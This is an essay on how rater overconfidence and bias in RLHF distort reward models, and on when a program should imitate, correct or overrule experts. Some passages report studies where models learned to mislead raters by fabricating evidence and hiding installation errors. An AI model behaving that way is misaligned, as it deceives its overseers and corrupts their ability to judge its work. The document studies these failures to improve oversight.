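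The size of the reward gap between A and B also affects how far training changes the chatbot. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies the old odds of A over B by exp(gap ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot used to give A and B equally often. With a gap of 2.2 instead of 0.41, it will give A 90 percent of the time instead of 60 if λ is 1, and 99 percent instead of 69 if λ is 0.5.

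### Why agreement does not reveal a shared bias

Developers often check data quality by measuring how much the raters agree. Two of the overconfident experts will agree about A and B 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but two calibrated experts will agree only 52 percent of the time, so the overconfident group's data will look better. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority makes the problem worse. A calibrated expert in the overconfident group would side with the majority on this pair 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the others, so the developers would remove the person with the best judgement.

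Statistical methods for combining raters' labels have the same weakness. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) explains that the standard methods estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers, but assume that raters err independently. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, instead allows that when judges agree, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias, and it updates both explanations as new judgements arrive. This can help only if some of the new judgements come from people or programs without the bias.

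AI judges often share biases too. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that AI judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two independent clinicians judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. However, one clinician approved 52 percent of the answers and the other 70 percent, so the stricter one was not necessarily right.

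Checking a small number of answers is much more informative. Suppose developers check 50 pairs on which nine in ten experts agreed, and find that the answer the experts favoured is better in only 30. The 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy of the consensus is then about 46 to 74 percent, well below the 90 percent rate of agreement.

### Whether confident answers win

Raters can favour confident answers without being overconfident themselves. A rater who doesn't know which of two answers is right may pick the one that sounds more confident.

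*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this preference in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedged wording, such as "I think it's", appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged text about 9 percent less often than plain text. The analysis did not control for correctness, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

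The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters did. When the researchers gave it the openings of answers about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7 percent of the time. If they in fact split about 54.5 to 45.5, the gap should be only 0.18. The comparison is rough because raters compared whole texts, not openings, but it suggests that a reward model can turn raters' mild dislike of hedging into a severe penalty.

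More controlled tests vary only how confident an answer sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence of either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3 to replies from a standard test set. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for replies marked as the worse of a pair in the test set.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader on a major benchmark, using questions with known answers. All five favoured a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

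A reward model's bias does not always come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that score vague answers above the specific ones that most human judges prefer. This evidence is limited, because the judges of vagueness were three of the researchers themselves, but it is a reason to examine the raters' choices before blaming them.

Confident wording also affects how sure people are of their own judgement. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were about 0.25 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI expressed high certainty. Whether the AI's advice was correct changed their confidence by only about 0.14 points. A confident reply can therefore win the comparison and also make the rater overconfident.

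Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training optimises a flawed imitation of human judgement. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to check the results under time limits. Training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. Raters also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. The models had learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses, for example by fabricating evidence and writing programs that were hard to read. Models trained on actual correctness misled the raters far less.

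### Overconfidence in the trained model

A model can become overconfident during training even if no rater ever judges it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training with automatically checked answers made language models more overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on seven benchmarks and found that optimising a reward produced overconfidence, whereas training a model to reproduce example answers tended to calibrate it.

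Raters can add to the problem in two ways. If they are too sure of their own judgement, they make the reward gap too wide, and the chatbot in the earlier example gives A 90 percent of the time when 60 percent would be right. If they dislike hedging, the chatbot learns to leave out its doubts while making as many mistakes as before. But a chatbot can also learn a false belief from overconfident raters and still express it cautiously, and a test of its wording would not detect the error.

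### Whether specialists know their limits

Hiring specialists would help with overconfidence if they knew better than lay raters when they might be wrong. Recent studies provide more evidence on specialists' accuracy and agreement than on their calibration.

Self-reported expertise is a poor guide even to accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who said they were experts in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for those who did not. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the online workers misunderstood what kind of expertise they were being asked about.

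Lay raters can share a bias that specialists lack. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), online workers gave higher ratings for empathy than experts did. Agreement between the two groups was low, with a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the experts could still be too sure of their ratings.

Specialists may also disagree about when to be unsure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers to 200 clinical questions. They agreed fairly well about which answers were correct (an average of 0.61 on a similar scale), but much less about which questions were difficult (0.21). At least some of them must have misjudged the difficulty, which makes it harder to know when to doubt an answer.

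Some evidence suggests that specialists recognise the limits of their expertise. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider judgements that conflicted with an AI's. They switched to the AI's view more often on questions near their field than on questions within it. In interviews for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the ten domain experts preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer. This is encouraging, since raters in the older datasets disliked hedging. Yet only one of the ten checked the AI's citations without first having a reason to. Developers should therefore measure how well calibrated specialists are.

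### Judging what the rater cannot see

A rater who sees only part of what an AI did has to guess the rest. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces. Those who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the AI described the piece precisely and the researchers added a hedge to its wrong moves, people accepted only 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the correct ones.

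The researchers knew which moves were wrong, but a deployed system would not. When they placed the hedges using the AI's uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at finding errors, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions. The participants also judged recordings, so the experiment did not show whether they would correct the AI in a live task.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that when the rater sees only part of what happened, standard training rewards what looks good to the rater, given what the rater believes about the rest. Suppose an assistant installs software, and a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −10. The rater reads a log with no error message, thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the installation worked, and so values the log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If the assistant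 has hidden an error, it scores 8 for an outcome worth −10. Showing the error would have scored −10, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

Suppose a policy looks best to the rater but is not actually best. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a policy must either make the rater overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, or sacrifice real value to make a good impression, for example by producing needlessly detailed logs. It may do both.

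Seeing an AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when 310 participants had access only to wrong answers prepared by the researchers. In a further experiment, AI advice nearly doubled people's reported confidence, and paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to abstain.

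### Asking raters how sure they are

A choice between two replies discards the rater's uncertainty. If ten calibrated experts are each 60 percent sure that A is better, all ten may pick A, and the reward model will treat their weak preference as unanimous. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers add an "unsure" option and track how often raters use it. Asking raters for a probability gives more information, but they need a reason to report it honestly.

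The payment rule strongly affects how much confidence raters report. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters who claimed certainty earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while saying "unsure" always paid $2. A rater who was 60 percent sure could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged unsure answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

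A better rule penalizes the rater by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0 (the Brier score). If A is better 60 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.33 for saying 0.9 and 0.24 for saying 0.6. Developers can also use the scored answers to correct later ones. If experts who say 90 percent are right 60 percent of the time, developers can train on 0.6 instead, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.41. This correction works only if the experts are equally overconfident about the questions that nobody can check.

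*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews earlier research in which raters' confidence was usually reliable and made combined labels more accurate, though unskilled raters tended to overestimate themselves. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a fallacy in an argument changed people's ratings of its logic much more than it changed their confidence. Paying raters for performance may not help, since it did not improve their accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

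Questions with known answers also help find careless raters. A model discussed in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the reward gap by a number for each rater, from 0 for random choices to 1 for ideal ones. This range excludes overconfident raters, who choose as if the gap were larger than it is. The experts in the medical example would need a multiplier of about 5.4.

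### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues developed two ways to stop training from rewarding high stated confidence. One retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of a chosen reply and lowers the score of a rejected one. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training, rewarding confidence when a reply scores above the recent average and penalising it when a reply scores below.

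The table gives results for one small language model answering without written reasoning. Each number is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect.

| Test | Standard training | Retrained reward model | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
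| School mathematics | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Both methods reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model was still extremely overconfident about mathematics, where it got only about one answer in ten right. Its confidence also remained a poor guide to which answers were correct. On the common-sense questions, correct answers had higher confidence than incorrect ones only 56 to 58 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The gap can shrink without any improvement on this measure, because a model that is right 77 percent of the time can close it completely by giving every answer 77 percent confidence.

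Neither method requires verified answers, so both are cheap, but neither corrects the raters' errors. If nine in ten experts wrongly prefer A, Leng and colleagues' first method will teach the reward model to favour the version of A that claims more certainty. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrates a reward model's probabilities to match raters' votes, which has the same limit, because in this example the recalibrated model would give A a 90 percent chance of being the better answer.

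Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They find the pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones and remove it before the model computes a score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1 percent. A similar correction for stated confidence was less dependable. It raised the correlation between the confidence one model rewarded and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it cut that correlation in another model from 0.35 to 0.13.

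The method could not remove the models' tendency to agree with users. Even on questions they could otherwise answer, the five models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Weakening this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, so developers need to test for several at once.

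### Accounting for the rater's beliefs

If developers know what a rater believed, they can sometimes infer what the rater values. In the installation example, the reward model assigns 8 to a log without errors and −10 to a visible failure. Suppose the developers know that the rater believed a clean log meant a 90 percent chance of success. The value of success, S, then satisfies 0.9 × S + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so S = 10. The program can now give a hidden failure its true value of −10. Because the developers already know the belief, they don't have to infer a bias and a reward jointly from behaviour.

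If the rater had never seen a visible failure, the equation would have two unknowns and many solutions. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain no matter how many comparisons the rater makes. In small experiments, modelling the rater's belief improved the results. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea by treating the rater's feedback as a judgment of what the rater thinks the AI did, but this work is theoretical. Someone still has to find out what real raters believe, and an overconfident rater's belief is easy to get wrong. If the rater was 99 percent sure of success, the rater would give the log 9.8, and developers who assumed 90 percent would infer that success was worth 12.

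### Rating after the outcome

Raters who see an outcome before they judge do not have to predict it. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to chatbots that advise customers. After a real or simulated customer acts on the advice, for instance by buying a product, a language model simulates what happens next. The rater then judges the advice after seeing the result. A chatbot that persuades a customer to buy the wrong product is no longer rewarded for the customer's initial satisfaction.

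The simulation introduces its own errors, and if it makes the product look better than it is, the rater will be too optimistic as well. Real outcomes avoid this problem but can take much longer to arrive. Raters may also blame good advice for bad luck, so they need to see many outcomes of the same kind of advice. Raters still decide how much each outcome matters, so showing them outcomes is a smaller change than replacing expert judgement with outcomes altogether.

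## Deciding whether to imitate, correct or learn from outcomes

A team that has estimated what its expert values and how he errs still has to decide what its program should do. The program can make the trades he would make (imitation), make the trades he would make without the error (correction), or ignore his trades and learn from how the players performed. Answering five questions in order mostly settles which is best.

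| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are outcomes recorded, and do they capture what matters? | Learn from outcomes, using the experts' observations as inputs | Keep learning from the experts' choices |
| Does the error always go in the same direction? | Consider a correction | Imitate, and average several experts to remove noise |
| Has anyone identified its cause? | Correct the cause, such as the forecast | Correct only the price, and only in the setting where someone measured the error |
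| Will the system act where the experts never did? | Don't rely on imitation or on a fixed correction to the price | Either may be good enough |
| May the system overrule the expert? | Act on the correction | Show it to the expert as advice |

Good outcome data come first because they can make much of the rest unnecessary.

Overconfidence can push a forecast in either direction. In the earlier example of scouts' grades, it added 9 points to the forecast for the player graded 80, but it would take 3 points off the forecast for a player graded 40. A program that subtracted 9 points from every forecast would fix the first but leave the second 12 points too low. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by the calibration slope fixes both. The size of the error can also vary. Sandholtz and colleagues cite research by Roach and Owens in which football coaches' fourth-down decisions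 reacted more to failures earlier in the game than to earlier successes. A correction estimated from whole seasons could then be too weak after a failure and too strong after a success.

The cause of the expert's overpayment matters most when conditions change. In the scouting model, halving his payment of 10 gives the right price, 5. With the better scouts in the earlier example, the right price rises to 10, so a program that still halved his payments would pay too little. A program that instead corrected his forecast using the new scouts' true error would pay 10.

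### What a model of an expert removes

Imitation has worked better than one might expect. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert in decisions for which nobody has good outcome data, such as when a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges from telephone calls who is in danger. He tested this on a task where the answers were known. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from 11 questionnaire scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's judgements, without using the diagnoses.

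The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to in 86 percent of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72 percent of the time. The usual explanation is that people get tired, bored or distracted and so judge identical cases differently, while a formula always scores them the same. The gain was modest, though. The average correlation with the true diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

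Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgements also removed most of the noise and raised the correlation to 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average brought no further gain, but a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Neither formula makes random errors, so the gap arose because the psychologists as a group gave some of the scores the wrong weight. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of their judgements will reproduce them.

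The scouting model shows how much an imitator could improve on an overconfident expert. In the earlier example, the expert's payments for a difference of 2 varied around 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Since the right payment is 5, his average squared error is 5² + 4² = 41. A program that always pays his average of 10 removes the noise but keeps all of the bias, so its squared error is 25.

Studies of this kind would not detect overconfidence anyway, because they measure accuracy by correlation. If an expert doubled the distance of every forecast from the average, the correlation with the outcomes would not change. Dawes defends the measure in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, arguing that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of options, so only the ranking matters. That is reasonable for university admissions, but a team deciding how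 much to give up for the better of two players also needs to know how much better that player is.

Dawes also changed his mind about why the formulas work. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) quotes his explanation from the previous year that a formula extracts the valid principles an expert follows imperfectly. This held only if the expert's departures from those principles were not systematically related to the evidence. Overconfidence breaks that condition, since the error grows as the scout's grade gets further from the average. But Dawes wrote "I was wrong" for a different reason, which was that formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas fitted to experts, as long as the direction of each weight was sensible.

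The table gives his results for psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Each number is a correlation with the ratings the faculty later gave the students.

| Method of prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating the committee | 0.25 |
| Formula fitted to later ratings, tested on other students | 0.38 |
| Formulas with random weights, on average | 0.39 |
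| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings. But the same pattern appeared in several other datasets, and it weakens the case for copying experts' weights. The experts' contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign.

Dawes describes a study that suggests how to use that knowledge. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula fitted to the features they had recorded did. A football team could likewise keep its scouts' separate grades for speed, strength and judgement, and learn from past players how much weight to give each. Dawes reports that fitted weights reliably beat equal weights only when there are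 about 15 to 20 cases for each input, so ten grades would require 150 to 200 past players.

### What the expert may know

Most of these comparisons gave the formula and the expert the same information. Dawes notes that a clinician who meets a patient may notice things that are hard to code, and that the studies left such observations out. The studies therefore show that people combine recorded facts poorly, but not that a program with only those facts would beat an expert who has more information.

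An expert may also understand the goal better than the analyst. Brill and Wyner observe that teams have hardly changed their approach to the draft since Massey and Thaler's study became famous, and ask whether the executives are misguided or the analysis is missing something. The lack of change is only weak evidence for the executives, since a customary price list and fear of criticism could also keep teams repeating a mistake. But it is a reason to give some weight to the possibility that the expert's price is right, especially when people disagree about how to interpret the evidence as much as they do for the draft.

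### Bargaining with a wrong price list

A team should often trade at the league's prices even if it is certain they are wrong. Massey and Thaler point out that the customary list prices the first pick at three times the 16th, although they estimate that players taken later in the round bring their teams more surplus value. Suppose a program learns from this to value the two picks equally. It might then trade the first pick for the 16th alone, which would be a bad trade because a rival that uses the list would have added other picks worth twice as much as the 16th.

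The program needs to track both what each pick is worth to the team and what other teams will give for it. Suppose a pick has a list price of 10 but is worth 5. A team that holds it should ask for 10 and refuse anything below 5, while a team that wants it should offer at most 5 and will usually not get it. A program that imitates other teams would therefore ask the right price when selling the pick but offer too much when buying it.

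The list is useful only while other teams follow it, so a program should estimate it from recent trades. The estimate is a forecast of other people's behaviour, which is the one thing an imitator learns directly, and the program doesn't need to know why teams trade on the terms they do.

### Learning from outcomes: hurricane forecasts

Learning from outcomes suits hurricane forecasting much better than it suits the football draft. The US National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 and could check each one within about five days, while a football team may wait five years to learn whether a pick was good.

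Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists the training variables. They include where each storm went and how strong it became, but no official forecasts, so the model did not learn by imitating the forecasters.

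Experts helped produce the storm records that the developers treat as the truth, which come from the Hurricane Center and the US Joint Typhoon Warning Center. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that analysts at the Hurricane Center use their judgement to smooth each storm's track afterwards, so the recorded position can differ by 5 to 10 miles from the storm's actual position at the time. That difference hardly matters for a five-day forecast, because the official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025.

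Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the Atlantic that year, the model's track forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the official ones up to three days ahead. The model's advantage grew in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida broadcaster Local 10, reports that up to September 6, the model's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days. The forecasters could consult the model while preparing their own forecasts, but they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its tracks.

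Correction worked better for storm strength. The model was only about as accurate as official forecasts of wind speed, and the most accurate method combined several models and corrected for their recent biases.

*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a correction can work when the error has a consistent direction. The European weather centre's AI model forecast winds that were almost 29 knots too low on average. The researchers trained a second program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the first one's errors, then tested it on storms from 2025. The average bias fell to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23, although the corrected forecasts were still too low for some of the strongest. The researchers had a long record of forecasts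 paired with outcomes, and a separate year of storms for testing. A team correcting its general manager has a much shorter record and would have to wait years for new outcomes to test its correction.

### When the outcome measure is too narrow

Learning from outcomes replaces the expert's errors with whatever errors the outcome measure contains. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute AI weather models' underestimation of storms to biases in their training data, which are reconstructions of past weather. The scoring rule can have a similar effect. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* explains that penalising a model for errors that build up over a long forecast also makes it smooth away fine detail that is hard to predict, which in a hurricane includes the strongest wind.

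A measure can also leave out something the experts value. Hurricane forecasters change their forecasts gradually, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Local 10 quotes James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, who thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A program that learned only to minimise the distance between forecast and storm would count the forecasters' steadiness as error.

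Measures of football players have similar gaps. Brill and Wyner note that a linebacker, a defensive player, may affect a play just by standing where the ball carrier wanted to go, which is hard to capture in a statistic. Studies of the draft, including theirs, usually count only what a player does under his first contract. This leaves out the later seasons of players like Tom Brady, who spent almost all of his 23 seasons with the team that drafted him.

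Suppose one prospect will be worth 8 to a team under his first contract and 6 afterwards, while another will be worth 10 and then 1. A program that learns only from first contracts will rate the second player higher by 2, although the first is worth 3 more in total.

Outcomes may depend on the belief that the program is meant to test. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, gives it less attention, and gets a poor tip. Similarly, if teams start early picks more often because those players cost more, a program that learned from starts would reproduce some of the teams' confidence in early picks.

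Before relying on a measure, a designer can ask the experts what it leaves out, add that to the measure, and check whether their choices then look better. Massey and Thaler did something similar when they increased the value assigned to superstars. If the choices look much better, the measure needs work before a program learns from it.

### How far to correct

When outcomes can't show whether the expert's choice is a mistake, the program has to allow for the chance that the expert is right. In the earlier example of a payment of 10, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the expert is overconfident and the right price is 5. Otherwise 10 is right, perhaps because the team values something the analyst has not measured. The correction factor of 0.5 is an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, so the corrected price of 5 has a standard error of 1.

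Three policies can be compared by their expected squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

- Imitating means paying 10. This is wrong by 5 with probability 0.6, so the expected squared error is 0.6 × 25 = 15.
- Correcting fully means paying about 5. This is wrong by 5 with probability 0.4, and the uncertainty in the factor adds 1² in either case, so the result is 0.4 × 25 + 1 = 11.
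- Correcting in proportion to the probability means moving 60 percent of the way from 10 to 5 and paying about 7. This is 2 too high with probability 0.6 and 3 too low with probability 0.4. The uncertainty shrinks to 0.6, so the result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.6² = 6.36.

In general, if p is the probability that the expert is biased and s is the share of the correction that the program applies,

expected squared error = 25 × p × (1 − s)² + 25 × (1 − p) × s² + s²

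The best share is 25p ÷ 26, close enough to p that the difference hardly matters. The table compares the policies as p changes.

| Probability that the expert is biased | Imitate | Correct fully | Correct in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 23.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

If the program must choose between imitating and correcting fully, it should correct when p is above 0.52. Correcting in proportion to p beats both whenever p is between zero and one. The advantage is small when p is near zero or one and largest at middle values, where the analyst is most uncertain.

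This works only when the program can choose an amount, and a trade is usually a yes-or-no decision. Suppose another team offers the better player at a fixed price of 8. If the program accepts, it gains 2 when the expert is right and loses 3 when he is biased, for an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1, so it should refuse. At a price of 6 the average is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = +1, so it should accept. The intermediate value of 7 is still useful as the highest price worth paying, but each decision will turn out to be either right or wrong.

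Making many such trades doesn't spread the risk either. If the expert is biased in one, he is probably biased in all of them, so a program that buys at 6 every time will either lose or gain on every trade. A cautious owner might prefer to start with a few trades.

### Overconfidence in the corrector

The calculation depends on two numbers the analyst supplies, and analysts can be overconfident too. If the standard error of the correction factor is really 0.3, three times what the analyst believes, then at p = 0.6 correcting fully has an expected squared error of 10 + 3² = 19, which is worse than imitating. The expected squared error of correcting in proportion rises only to about 9.2.

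Overstating the probability of bias can do more harm. If the analyst believes it is 0.6 when the evidence supports only 0.2, the program pays about 7 and has an expected squared error of 8.4, compared with 5 for leaving the expert's price alone. By the formula, a partial correction beats imitation as long as the share is less than about 1.9 times the true probability, so an analyst can overestimate p considerably and still help.

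Fourth-down models are a good example, because people have used them for years to criticise coaches. According to Sandholtz and colleagues, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) found that estimates of the best fourth-down policy based on win probability often understate their uncertainty. In Romer's example, going for it raised a team's chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points. If the standard error were 1 point, an analyst could be about 99 percent sure that going for it was better, but only about 78 percent sure if it were 3 points.

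Going for it would still be the better bet for someone who knew nothing else. But the coach knows other things, such as whether a blocker is injured, and an analyst who is 78 percent sure should need much less evidence of that kind to change their mind than one who is 99 percent sure.

Some errors in these models also go in a consistent direction. Sandholtz and colleagues cite work by Daly-Grafstein, who found that selection in the data makes the models' advice too aggressive. If coaches go for it mainly when their chances are unusually good, their success rate overstates their chances on the plays where they kicked. Suppose attempts succeed 60 percent of the time but would succeed only 50 percent of the time on the plays where coaches kicked. A program that used 60 percent for those plays would be overconfident that kicking was a mistake. Rounding distances to whole yards, as mentioned earlier,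 has a similar effect. Part of the gap between coaches and models was therefore the models' mistake, though this doesn't show that coaches were right to be as cautious as they were.

Analysts can test their own calibration the same way they test the experts'. Before the program overrules an expert, they can write down how much better they expect its decisions to be, then compare that forecast with the results. If they forecast a gain of 2 per trade and the average gain is 1, their calibration slope is about 0.5, and they should shrink their corrections accordingly.

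### Who may overrule the expert

A program's greater accuracy does not by itself justify letting it make the decision. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes AI models as guidance for forecasters, who remain responsible for the official forecast. Hogsett says that no model will ever be perfect and that lives would be at greater risk without experts to interpret the models. He also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. By the National Hurricane Center's own figures, that was not quite true of Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, and it was clearly untrue of track forecasts in the first part of the 2026 season. Accuracy alone therefore no longer justifies keeping forecasters in charge, but doing so can still be sensible if their steadiness and explanations help people decide whether to leave home.

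Whether a program may overrule an expert can depend on what they disagree about. A program with a record of accurate forecasts may be entitled to replace a general manager's forecast of how a player will perform. But the owner decides whether the team should want a star, and forecasting accurately doesn't give the program authority over that decision.

People may also overrule a program for poor reasons. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have beaten it. The clinicians also made errors, but presumably noticed them less. A fairer test is to record every time the expert overrules the program and check who was right. If the expert is right in 60 of 100 such cases, the 95 percent range for the true rate is about 50 to 70 percent, which is some evidence that the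 expert knows something that isn't in the program.

### Signs that a correction is failing

Corrected forecasts should have a calibration slope of about one. A slope well above one means the program has corrected too much. If the expert's true slope is 0.8 and the program assumes 0.5, its forecasts will have a slope of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and it will undervalue the best players.

The expert may also change in response to the correction. Suppose the general manager sees his calibration record, starts to forecast accurately, and offers 5. A program that still halves his offers will pay 2.5. If he instead resents the correction and doubles his usual offer to 20 to defeat it, the program will pay 10 again. The program should therefore record what the expert thought before he saw its answer, and the analyst should re-estimate the correction regularly.

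Other warnings come from outside the forecasts. The chosen measure may improve while something else the team cares about gets worse. For example, the team may get more starts but fewer wins. The program may also begin to propose trades unlike any in the record, for which nobody has measured the expert's error.

When these signs appear, the program can ask before it acts. Questions are most valuable for close decisions. In the yes-or-no example, the program is indifferent between buying and refusing at a price of 7, and finding out for certain whether the expert was biased would be worth up to 1.2. That value falls to 0.6 at a price of 6 and 0.8 at a price of 8. The general manager would also soon tire of being asked about every trade.

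If nobody can answer in time, the program can defer to the expert. This is the better fallback when he has seen something that the data leave out, or when the disagreement is about what the team wants, but it is a poor one when he is repeating the error that the correction was meant to fix. If the decision is about an amount and the evidence of bias is still reasonably good, the program can apply a smaller correction while the analyst finds out what went wrong. For example, if the analyst lowers the probability of bias from 0.6 to 0.3, the program would offer 8.5 for the player instead of 7.
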